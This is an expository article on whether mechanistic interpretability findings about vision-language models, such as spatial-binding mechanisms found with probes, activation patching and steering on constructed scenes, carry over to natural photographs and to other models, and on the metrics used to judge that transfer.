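# Whether mechanistic findings transfer to natural images and to other models

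## What a mechanistic finding is and what it would mean for it to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Its developers choose the architecture and training data, but not the computation that the trained network performs, and nobody can read that computation directly off the billions of numbers in the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation by studying the network's internals. A mechanistic finding is a claim about which internal parts or representations of a model produce a behaviour, and how.

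Researchers mostly make mechanistic findings using simple images they construct, in one model or a few. Constructing the images lets them make pairs that differ in exactly one respect. A finding transfers if it also holds on other data or in another model. People use VLMs on photographs, and developers keep replacing their models, so a finding that does not transfer has few uses and soon becomes outdated.

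### From an image to an answer

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests five VLMs on questions about the relative positions of objects in an image. For example, an image might show a green, a red and a blue square in a row, from left to right, and the model is asked what colour the square to the left of the red one is. The paper presents its fullest results for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose dimensions are easy to follow.

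The model cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. At the image size in this experiment, that makes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises each vector over many layers, using information from the others. The pixels in a patch do not record where the patch was in the image, so the encoder needs a position code. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a different group, describes two designs. In every encoder layer, Qwen2.5-VL rotates the vectors that govern attention by angles proportional to the patch's row and column. InternVL3 adds a learned position vector once, before the first layer.

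The connector, a small network, then merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single vector, called a visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen2.5-VL and its successor has two layers and outputs vectors of the same length as the language model's. The example image yields 144 visual tokens in a 12-by-12 grid. Each square in the image covers four tokens, and the remaining 132 represent plain background.

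The visual tokens then enter the language backbone, the language model inside the VLM, alongside the vectors for the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL the patch vectors go into the context just as the vector for any word would. The backbone then processes both kinds of token together.

At each token position the backbone keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

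h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where Attn is the attention module, MLP is a small feed-forward network, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention module has added its part. Because everything is a sum, the vector at any layer equals the input vector plus all that the layers have added so far, and researchers can credit a change to a particular component.

An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position t, the head weights every position t′ by the softmax over t′ of q(t)·k(t′)/√d, where d is the length of these shorter vectors. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at t. Heads therefore move information between positions, while the MLP processes each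 position separately.

The prompt in this experiment ends at the word "is", and the model produces its answer by converting the final vector at that last position into a probability for each possible next word. The visual tokens are at other positions, so attention heads somewhere in the backbone's 28 layers must move the information needed to write "green" to the last position. A mechanistic finding about this task would specify what information they move, from which positions, and in which layers.

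### Reading, replacing and adding vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. A linear probe computes ŷ = Wh + b from a vector h, with W and b fitted to labelled examples. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained such probes on the visual tokens of 90 images to tell which of three places an object occupied, and on 30 further images the probes were right almost every time. This shows that the visual tokens contain the object's place in the row, but not that the model uses it there. When the researchers exchanged only the tokens of the left and right squares, on which they had trained the probe, the model's answer did not reliably change. It did change when they also exchanged the surrounding strips of background. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that probes detect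 correlations, not causal variables.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether the model uses a vector. Researchers run the model on two inputs, take an internal vector from one run, put it in the same place in the other run, and let the rest of the computation continue. In the running example, the second input could be an image with other colours and a question whose answer is its third square, which is black. Cui, Prakash and colleagues moved the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, across 100 such pairs. At layers 0 to 19 the answer didn't change, so in the running example it stayed green. At layers 20 to 22 it became blue, the colour of the third square in the *original* image, so the vector there carries something like "the third one" without a colour. From layer 23 on the answer became black, so by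 then the vector carries the colour itself. Researchers call the colourless representation ordering information, because it represents an object's place regardless of what the object is.

The meaning of the result also depends on which run the vector comes from. Cui, Yang and colleagues explain that putting a vector from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether the intact vector is necessary for the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient.

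Interventions can mislead too, because damaging a computation also changes its answers. Cui, Yang and colleagues left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column numbers in the encoder's position code. On 84.3 to 93.2% of the left–right questions in CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, three models then gave the same answer as they give for the flipped image. This result isn't decisive, because the questions have only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes the answer also produces the predicted one. Shifting the code by half the grid flipped most answers as well. Random rearrangements of the code do provide some evidence that the objects' order in it affects the answer. On the questions where the researchers could locate both objects, rearrangements that reversed the objects' order flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers than those that kept it.

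Steering means adding a chosen vector, multiplied by some strength, to the model's internal state to change its output. If it works, the vector's direction can change the behaviour, but it may be only one of several ways the model represents that behaviour. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a single direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but that other, unidentified structures may have the same effect.

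### Other images and other models

A model's weights stay the same when its input changes from constructed scenes to natural images, so the layers, heads and vectors that researchers identified on coloured squares still exist when the input is a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. But their function can change. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single attention head often has several unrelated roles, so a head that handles order among squares may do something else in a street scene. The model may also encode the relevant information without using it. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite a case in which the depth order of objects remained linearly decodable from the visual tokens while the model's answer followed a misleading cue in the picture. In such a case, the probe would transfer, but the claim that the model answers from the decoded information would not.

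Nothing carries over literally from one model to another, even within one family. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) lists 24 backbone layers and vectors of length 2,048 for Qwen3.5-2B, but 32 layers and length 4,096 for Qwen3.5-9B, so a vector from the smaller model does not fit into the larger one. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists 32, 27 and 24 layers for the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. All three encoders have 16 attention heads per layer, but nothing in training makes the fifth head in one model do the same thing as the fifth head in another.

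Equal sizes would not solve the problem either. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so a model could hold the same information in a rotated coordinate system and compute just as well. Models can also be wired differently. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL feeds features from several depths of its encoder directly into the first three layers of the backbone. A finding about what the visual tokens contain when they enter the backbone would cover only part of what the backbone receives.

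### Four grains of claim

"The finding transfers" can therefore mean quite different things. This matters because authors often demonstrate one of them and readers take away another.

The loosest claim is that the same algorithm recurs, even if it runs in different layers or uses a different vector for "third". The patching experiment described above suggests a two-stage algorithm in which the model first determines which place in the row the question is about, then looks up the colour at that place. Cui, Prakash and colleagues report the same two stages, in the same order, in all five of their VLMs, and with geometric shapes and pictures of objects as well as with squares.

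A stricter claim is that the same vector transfers. The same group trained a probe on What'sUp, a set of staged photographs of two objects, and used its direction to steer a model on COCO-spatial, which pairs COCO photographs with questions about the relative position of two objects. This steering corrected 48% of the model's errors, compared with 47% for a probe trained on COCO-spatial itself. The vector can carry over from one kind of image to another because the model stays the same.

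One can also claim that the same components are responsible for the behavior. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cui, Yang and colleagues traced the effect of mirroring the position code to the four encoder layers in which patches attend to the whole image instead of a local window, and chiefly to the last of the four. Mirroring the code also flips most answers in InternVL3-2B, so the dependence on the position code recurs there. But InternVL3 adds its position code only once, before the first layer, so one cannot repeat the layer-by-layer edit or test the claim about the last of those four layers.

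The last claim is that the effect is equally strong. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues strengthened ordering information on COCO-spatial, they corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random directions corrected 10% and 13%, so roughly 31 and 41 percentage points are specific to ordering information. These percentages are hard to compare between models because they depend on how many errors each model makes and of what kind. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so there were few errors to correct, and a small gain would be little evidence about whether the mechanism is present.

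One of these claims can be true while another is false, because they describe different things. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and two networks can carry out the same steps with unrelated vectors, much as two programs can sort a list while storing it differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models: Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture that carries information forward in a running state. Both contain an analogous circuit (a set of connected components that together perform a task) for continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In Mamba, however, the information about a token tends to enter the running state one position later. A researcher who repeated the transformer experiment position by position would look in the wrong place and might mistakenly conclude that the mechanism was absent. Layer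 numbers also differ. Features in layer *l* of the 12-layer Pythia mostly had their closest match around layer 2*l* of the 24-layer Mamba, so "the same layer" can at best mean the same relative depth.

Conversely, a vector might work even if the algorithm has not transferred. If adding an "order" direction improves answers about photographs, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model might ordinarily reach those answers another way. Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude from their steering results that the mechanism from the constructed scenes also governs natural images. They have good evidence for the vector but only indirect evidence for the full sequence of stages on photographs, and they acknowledge that causal interventions are hard to design in natural settings.

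An intervention's effect size can vary even when the algorithm, vector and components stay the same. The same study found that the language backbone can build some ordering information itself when the researchers remove what the vision encoder supplies. If cluttered photographs weaken the encoder's signal, the backbone could contribute more, and intervening on the encoder's signal alone would then have a smaller effect.

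### The universality hypothesis

The question of transfer between models goes back to a conjecture about image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed "universality", the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations that responds to something meaningful in the input. Their best example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges at a particular orientation, which they found in four image models of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence covered only a couple of low-level features, and they did not know whether those were typical.

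Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could make something like a periodic table of features and look for each one in every new model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing. Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others afresh for each model.

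Later work has divided the hypothesis into versions that are close to the grains above. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If strong universality holds, detailed findings and the tools that researchers build on them should carry over fairly readily to other models, but if only the weak version holds, even a complete account of one model might fail to generalise to the next.

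Wang and colleagues divide the question by what changes between the models: the training run, the size, the architecture, or the language or modality of the data. Two VLMs from different developers usually differ in several of these, so a finding's failure to transfer between them does not by itself identify the cause.

For a long time, few researchers could test whether findings transfer, because they all studied much the same models. According to the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of mechanistic work had dealt with three families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. VLMs belong to none of them. The review separates the question of whether a *method* developed on one architecture can run on another from the question of whether the *conclusions* hold there, and it leaves both largely open. Activation patching runs without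 difficulty on a VLM, but experiments have to show whether it finds the same thing, and the comparisons so far cover few models. Cui, Prakash and colleagues studied five VLMs from three families, and three of the five are Qwen models.

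## Why mechanisms are studied in constructed scenes, and what such scenes leave out

Activation patching transfers everything a vector represents, so a researcher can tell which difference between two images changed the answer only if the images differ in a single respect. Ordinary photographs differ in many ways. If one shows a cup to the left of a plate and another, taken in a different kitchen, shows a cup to the right, they also differ in lighting, camera distance, the pattern on the cup and whatever else is on the counter, and any of these could explain a changed answer. The tokens may not line up either. Qwen2.5-VL keeps each image's aspect ratio, as Cui, Yang and colleagues note, so a tall photograph and a wide one produce token grids of different shapes, and a token in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

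Cui, Prakash and colleagues use patching only on scenes they built or assembled themselves, because they argue that unmodified photographs cannot currently supply the image pairs that patching needs. Building a scene also lets the researchers know where each object is. In their images of coloured squares, the fixed layout determines which tokens belong to each object, but for photographs they first had to find each object's bounding box.

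### Scenes generated by a program

*CLEVR* (Johnson et al., 2016) introduced 100,000 constructed images and about a million questions. Johnson and colleagues wanted a test that systems could not pass by exploiting biases in the data. For example, a system may correctly answer "snow" to "What covers the ground?" because people tend to ask that question about snowy photographs.

The CLEVR generator starts with a scene graph, which lists three to ten objects with their shape, size, material, colour and position, and records the spatial relations between them. Three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours give 96 possible kinds of object. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the scene with the lights and camera shifted slightly at random. Objects may partly hide one another but never intersect, and the generator keeps a margin between their centres so that "left" and "right"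 are less likely to be ambiguous.

Each question also exists as a small program. "How many red things are there?" corresponds to

count(filter_color(red, scene()))

which takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Running the program on the scene graph gives the correct answer without anyone looking at the picture. The generator discards questions that don't pick out a unique object, as well as questions in which part of the description does no work. It samples the rest so that, within a family of similar questions, each answer comes up about equally often. As a result, a baseline system that read only the question was right about 12.5% of the time when the question was which of eight colours an object had, which is chance.

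The scene graph is the most useful part for a mechanistic experiment. A researcher can turn one red cube blue, keep the lights and camera where they were, and render the scene again. This gives two images that differ only in the cube's color, with a known answer for each.

Researchers can also use the generator to change a correlation deliberately. In condition A of CLEVR's Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT), cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes, and spheres can be any colour in both conditions. Johnson and colleagues trained systems on condition A and tested them on both. From A to B, their best system's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same. The system had evidently learned which colours cubes usually have and relied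 on that even when the image showed a different colour.

A probe trained to tell cubes from cylinders on images from condition A can also succeed by using only the colour. Testing it on held-out images from condition A won't reveal this, but in condition B such a probe would be wrong almost every time.

Johnson and colleagues warned against treating accuracy on CLEVR as an end in itself, because a hand-crafted system with built-in knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well there and fail everywhere else. Questions about photographs can also require knowledge that no scene graph contains. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking whether a street scene could date from the early 1950s, which requires some knowledge of cars.

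### What photographs add

In COCO (Common Objects in Context), annotators outlined and named objects from 80 categories. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) lists lighting, object diversity and ambiguity as the main things computer-generated images can fail to reflect. But different features of photographs can undermine different kinds of conclusions about mechanisms.

Clutter mostly casts doubt on claims about the form of a representation. In an image of three evenly spaced squares, the third square from the left is also the one at the far right, so an experiment may not distinguish a code for rank from a code for coordinates. On a kitchen counter with twenty objects, the third from the left is no longer at the far right, and it isn't clear which objects the model would rank. It might rank only the two objects in the question, or it might use a different code.

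Occlusion can make it harder to tell which tokens hold the information. If a cup stands partly behind a kettle, some visual tokens cover pieces of both, and swapping the cup's tokens also moves part of the kettle. A researcher could then credit the cup's tokens with an effect that comes from the kettle.

Objects in photographs also vary widely in size, so the strength of effects is hard to compare. Each coloured square in the constructed scenes covers four visual tokens, whereas in a photograph a bus may cover a hundred and a distant bird only part of one. Patching "the object" therefore replaces very different amounts of the input, and a weak effect for the bird would be poor evidence about whether the mechanism is present. Apparent size also correlates with distance from the camera, so a probe trained to predict depth may rely on size instead.

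Cui, Prakash and colleagues found information about the squares' order in the background tokens around them. On a white background, those tokens have little else to represent. In a street scene, they also have to represent brickwork, windows and pedestrians, so the information about order could be weaker there or stored in other tokens. Some interventions also depend on an empty background. To remove the encoder's ordering information, the researchers replaced all background tokens with tokens from a blank image. They omitted this experiment even for staged photographs because a precise version is hard to construct, so their evidence that the backbone can build ordering information by itself comes only from constructed scenes.

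Changing the background can also alter a model's behaviour. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) varied one property of an image at a time without moving the objects. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had about twice the relative counting error on a dotted background as on a plain blue one.

Some objects usually occur together, which allows a model to answer without using the image. Mugs are usually on tables, so the language backbone can guess "on" from the question alone. This makes it harder to test whether a mechanism is necessary. If a researcher removes the layout information from the visual tokens and the answer stays correct, the model may have guessed from the question. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 VLMs that used blank images as a control. Every capable model based its left–right answers on the image, but answers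 about vertical relations relied largely on prior expectations. A mechanism for vertical order that researchers find with coloured squares might therefore contribute little on photographs, even if it is intact.

Uncertain labels affect effect sizes, especially for accurate models. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, estimated human accuracy on COCO-spatial at 97.3% from 100 sampled items. Annotators judged whether the correct caption was the obvious choice, so perhaps one item in forty has no obvious answer. This hardly matters for a model that gets 40% of the items wrong. But Qwen2-VL-7B got only 11 of 279 wrong, about 4%, in the tests by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, and a good share of those could be doubtful items. Correcting the model's errors on such items would mean pushing it towards debatable labels.

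Photographs have biases too, so they aren't a neutral standard. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains too many iconic views of single objects, and that models can score highly by exploiting such regularities. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite a case in which randomly shuffling the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, an earlier VLM, barely changed its accuracy on CV-Bench, whose questions are about photographs, but sharply lowered it on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts. Anyone who had tested the model only on CV-Bench might have concluded that the position of its visual tokens doesn't matter.

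### Steps between the two

Researchers can make constructed scenes more natural in small steps. The smallest step replaces the coloured squares with pictures of real objects, such as an apple, a key or a bell, in the same three places. The next puts the objects on real backgrounds. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tried 15 background photographs with two models and found consistent behaviour across all of them. The background tokens still held information about order, and changing the answer still required exchanging whole strips of the image. This is good evidence that the spread of information into the background isn't a by-product of white space. But the objects are still the same size and evenly spaced, and none of them hides another.

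Staged photographs allow less control. Kamath and colleagues made What'sUp by placing household objects in different positions and photographing them with a tripod. The collection has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four, and within a set as little as possible changes apart from the spatial relation. Half of the collection shows an object on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The other half shows two objects of more similar size on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. Each relation appears equally often, including unusual ones such as a dog on a table, so a model that always guesses that things are on tables gets only a quarter of a table set right. The light, shadows and textures in these photographs are real, but the scenes contain hardly any clutter.

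The patching experiments described earlier needed images with three objects, but What'sUp photographs have two. Cui, Prakash and colleagues therefore merged pairs of photographs that share a reference object, so that a chair, for example, has a book on one side and a lamp on the other. This gave them 1,074 composites, all arranged horizontally.

Another approach is to edit an existing photograph. Recolouring an object is the easiest edit, easier than moving it, because it can leave the object's shape and position unchanged. Kamath and colleagues recoloured 25 of their objects in red, yellow, green and blue. Four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, picked the right colour every time. On the spatial relations in What'sUp photographs, the same four averaged 31%, where chance is 25%.

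Mirroring a photograph reverses left and right without any retouching, but the original and mirrored images differ in several ways inside the model. As Cui, Yang and colleagues explain, a flip changes the orientation of the content within each patch, the place that the encoder's position code assigns to that content, and its place in the token sequence that enters the backbone. Any writing in the picture also comes out backwards. They therefore mirrored only the position code.

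Researchers can also use inpainting, in which an image generator removes or replaces one object and fills the gap to match its surroundings. The rest of the photograph can stay unchanged, but the fill may get a shadow, a reflection or the grain of a tabletop slightly wrong. The experiment then needs a control edit that introduces similar artifacts without changing the property under study.

The last step, COCO-spatial, uses unedited photographs. Kamath and colleagues used COCO's object annotations to select 2,687 images from its validation set. They kept an image only if it contained a single instance of each object named in the caption and each took up at least 3% of the image. An object can be both above and to the left of another, so the two captions for an image always give relations that can't both be true, such as "left of" and "right of".

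These filters make COCO-spatial considerably easier than COCO. The smallest objects cover 3% of the image, or a little over four tokens on a grid of 144 visual tokens, so they are about as large as the coloured squares. The model never has to work out which of several cups a question refers to. A finding that holds on COCO-spatial has therefore been tested with real backgrounds and objects the question doesn't ask about, but not with very small targets or several objects of the same kind. Because the images don't come in pairs, researchers can use them for probing and steering but not for patching.

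### How a conclusion can depend on its dataset

A simple scene may let a model use a shortcut, and some questions in CLEVR allow this despite the dataset's careful design. Suppose a question asks about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere. If that is the only purple cube in the front half of the image, a system can find it without relating it to the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues removed such questions, their best system did significantly worse at naming attributes, and they concluded that the systems hadn't learned what the spatial relations mean.

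The coloured-squares experiments allow a similar shortcut. The question always refers to the middle item, so "left of" always means the first place in the row and "right of" the third. A model could pick the correct place from the direction word alone, without finding the reference square. Patching would still show a colourless representation of "the third one" followed by a colour, but producing it would take a simpler computation than a photograph requires, where the reference object can be anywhere. The same shortcut is possible in the composites, because their reference object is also in the middle.

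A probe may also succeed because the stimuli are trivially easy to separate. If three objects always occupy the same three places, a probe can classify them by anything that differs consistently between those places, including their coordinates in the image, and test images with the same layout can't reveal which property it uses. Cui, Prakash and colleagues checked this with two layouts of squares, one shifted so that its leftmost square fell where the other's rightmost square had been. They trained probes on vectors from various depths of the vision encoder. On Gemma-3-4b, probes that were perfect on the layout they were trained on were right at most 10% of the time on the shifted one, well below the 33% expected from guessing. On Qwen2-VL-7B, they were right at most 60% of the time.

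The group then trained a single probe on both layouts, so the same position was labeled "right" in some images and "left" in others. From the tenth encoder layer on, the probe's accuracy was above 94% in both models, which would not be possible from coordinates alone. The encoder therefore seems to represent rank as well as absolute position. With only two layouts, however, the probe could also learn to identify the layout and combine that with the coordinates. Testing it on a third layout, absent from the training data, would be a stronger test of whether the encoder represents rank.

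Finally, researchers often analyse only the items that the model answers correctly, because it makes little sense to trace how a model produces the right answer when it doesn't. The resulting account describes only the model's successes, and the filter removes more data from some datasets than from others. Gemma-3-4b named the right square in 98% of the coloured-square images but was right on only 62% of the What'sUp composites. Cui, Prakash and colleagues kept a pair of images only if the model answered both correctly. If the two answers were independent, 96% of the coloured-square pairs would pass, but only 38% of the composite pairs. Finding the same mechanism in both datasets may therefore mean only that the model uses it on the composites it answers correctly.

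Some answers will also be correct by chance. Pixtral-12B was right on 55% of the coloured-square images. If it either identified the correct colour or picked one of the three at random with equal probability, it identified the colour about a third of the time, and about 40% of its correct answers were due to chance. Requiring two correct answers per pair makes such successes less common but doesn't eliminate them.

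The COCO-spatial experiment selects items in the opposite way, steering the model on those it got wrong. The evidence from squares therefore differs from the evidence from photographs both in the kind of image and in whether the model succeeded.

### Earlier cases in which the interpretation changed with the data

Researchers had run into this problem with language models before they studied VLMs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. Within one collection of texts, the top sentences for a neuron often shared an obvious theme, so the neuron seemed to represent that theme. In another collection, the top sentences for the same neuron could share a different theme. The researchers found the same effect for directions in the activation space, and attributed it partly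 to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any such interpretation on several datasets.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on tests of systematic generalisation, such as more deeply nested brackets. Either version sometimes generalised where the other didn't. An account of a VLM as a few steps operating on "first", "second" and "third" is also a simplification, and researchers have checked it mostly on scenes like those they derived it from.

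Feature visualisations are images optimised to activate a particular unit as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues used them as evidence about what the units in image classifiers detect. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) later found that ordinary classifiers process these images very differently from natural ones, so the visualisations are doubtful evidence about how a network handles photographs. A picture of three squares is far less strange than an optimised image, so this result doesn't apply directly to constructed scenes. But it does mean that researchers have to check whether a model processes artificial images as it does photographs.

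More recent checks on VLMs have given mixed results. Sengupta and colleagues tried several ways of changing how much attention the backbone pays to visual tokens, on both synthetic images and photographs from FSC-147, a counting benchmark. They report similar qualitative trends on the two, and some interventions that used object outlines helped on both. Others had opposite effects on the two. In Kimi-VL, increasing attention to the visual tokens in the middle layers cut counting accuracy from 32% to 17% on the synthetic images but raised it from 16% to 28% on the photographs. The average relative error on the photographs barely changed, from 0.301 to 0.307, so the gain may not reflect better counting. Still, a researcher who tested only the synthetic images would have concluded that this intervention seriously harms counting, but the photographs show no such harm.

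## How transfer is measured

Whether the intervention on Kimi-VL helped it count in photographs depends on whether we measure accuracy or average error. Researchers have no standard measure of transfer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, notes that interventions can test a proposed circuit but that researchers do not agree on how to assess whether an interpretation generalises. The studies in the following sections mostly use four measures, two for interventions that replace vectors and two for interventions that add them.

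### Measures for replacing a vector

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares a network with an algorithm that researchers think it carries out. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, pick a variable in the algorithm, such as "place in the row", and the internal vector that is supposed to hold it. They then take two inputs, a base and a source, and make the same swap in both systems. The algorithm runs on the base with the variable's value from the source, and the network runs on the base with the vector from the source. The measure is

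IIA = (pairs for which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs)

In the coloured-squares example, the algorithm would return blue, the third colour in the base image. The network's output matches this at layers 20 to 22, but from layer 23 on the network returns black.

Geiger and colleagues give a toy example of a network that gives the correct output for every input but doesn't follow the algorithm proposed to explain it. The network has two hidden units and reports whether both of its inputs are true. In the algorithm, each unit stores one input, but in the network each unit also depends slightly on the other input. Suppose we take the first unit's value on the input (true, false), which is 0.45, and put it into a run on (false, true), where the second unit's value is 0.50. The algorithm now has two true values and returns true, but the network adds 0.45 and 0.50 to get 0.95, which is below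 its threshold of 1, and returns false.

The network's IIA is 81.25%, or 26 of 32 swaps. That is only 6.25 points above what a network would score by always returning false, because 24 of the 32 swaps should return false. Of the eight swaps that should return true, only two do. The choice of pairs can also inflate IIA. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA is just ordinary accuracy when base and source are the same input.

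Papers also differ in how they compute the score. Cui, Prakash and colleagues average the probability of the predicted answer instead of counting agreements. If a model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 on every pair, it scores 60% by their method and 100% by the original one.

Belief shift doesn't require an algorithm. It measures how much of the difference between two runs comes from the vectors that researchers replace. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, use it with photographs and their mirror images:

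belief shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_counterfactual)

Here P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original image, and the counterfactual is the mirrored image. A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means the model answers as it does for the mirrored image.

The formula is written with probabilities, but Kang and colleagues compute it with log probabilities, which can change the result. Suppose the probability is 0.8 for the original image, 0.2 for the mirrored one and 0.4 after patching. The belief shift is then 0.67 with probabilities but 0.5 with log probabilities.

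The ratio also becomes unreliable when the two runs hardly differ. As a control, Kang and colleagues changed an image's colours instead of mirroring it. This barely affects whether the answer is "left" or "right", so the denominator was close to zero and the values ranged from about −20 to 20. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a similar ratio for restoring a vector from an intact run, and clips it to between 0 and 1. Clipping removes the extreme values, but it also gives a patch that worsens the answer the same score as one that has no effect.

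### Measures for adding a vector

The simplest measure of steering is the share of failures corrected:

share corrected = (errors that become correct) / (errors before the intervention)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly. Adding a probe's direction corrects 40 of them, and adding a random direction of the same size, as a control, corrects 10. The figure to compare between models or datasets is the difference, 30%.

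This measure doesn't count correct answers that the intervention makes wrong. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4b at one fixed strength and retested it on all 440 COCO-spatial questions, they corrected 22.6% of its errors but turned 18.5% of its correct answers into errors. Accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%.

Recovery compares a tool from elsewhere with one built for the model itself. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, use it for vectors that they carry from one language model to another:

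recovery = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E can be accuracy or any other effect of interest. E_0 is its value without a tool, E_native its value with the model's own tool, and E_carried its value with the carried tool. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% without a tool, 70% with its own and 65% with a carried one. The carried tool gives 15 of the 20 percentage points that the model's own tool gives, so recovery is 15/20, or 75%.

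If the model's own tool raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%, a carried tool that reached 53% would have a recovery of 150%, even though it answered just one more question in a hundred correctly. Armstrong and colleagues therefore include a model as a target only if its own tool works well enough. For example, a model's own direction for refusing requests must raise refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. This is sensible, but it means that average recovery describes only models whose own tool has an effect. A model that lacks the mechanism would be left out of the average instead of lowering it.

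### Controls

Adding a large vector disturbs a model whatever the vector represents, so a vector's effect is best judged against that of noise. Kang and colleagues found that their location vectors reversed about 64% of answers in the median model, and that noise vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. Doing better than a random vector shows that a direction matters to the later layers, but not that it matters because it represents order. A stricter control would be a direction of the same size that represents something else, such as colour. Armstrong and colleagues also control for the carrying procedure by putting a random direction from the source model through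 the same map as the real tool. This would reveal whether the map turns any input into something useful.

Researchers usually try several steering strengths and report the best, which can also inflate results. Suppose a useless vector had a 5% chance of correcting any given error at each of 15 strengths, independently. If researchers counted an error as corrected whenever any strength worked, the vector would appear to correct 54% of errors. In practice, neighbouring strengths have similar effects, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be considerable. The 40% correction rate mentioned earlier for Gemma-3-4b used the best strength for each question. With one strength for all questions, the rate was 27%.

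Even a single strength should be chosen on different questions from those used for the final score. Cui, Prakash and colleagues chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest. Kang and colleagues instead reported the three layers where their location vectors had the greatest effect, and measured noise at those same layers. This somewhat favours the location vectors, because noise might have had a greater effect at other layers.

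An experiment also needs a model that does better than chance but still makes a fair number of errors. On questions with two options, an intervention that only made the model guess would correct about half of its errors. Cui, Prakash and colleagues reduce this problem by asking each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counting it as correct only if both answers are right. Guessing then succeeds 25% of the time, and a model that always picks the first option never succeeds. When a model makes few errors, the share corrected is very uncertain. Steering corrected three of Qwen2-VL-7B's 11 errors on COCO-spatial, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 6% to 61%.

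### The unit of sampling

A score estimates an average over a population of inputs and interventions. Asiaee recommends stating which inputs and interventions are included, because changing either changes the claim. IIA on coloured squares and IIA on photographs therefore estimate different quantities, and a claim of transfer is about how they compare.

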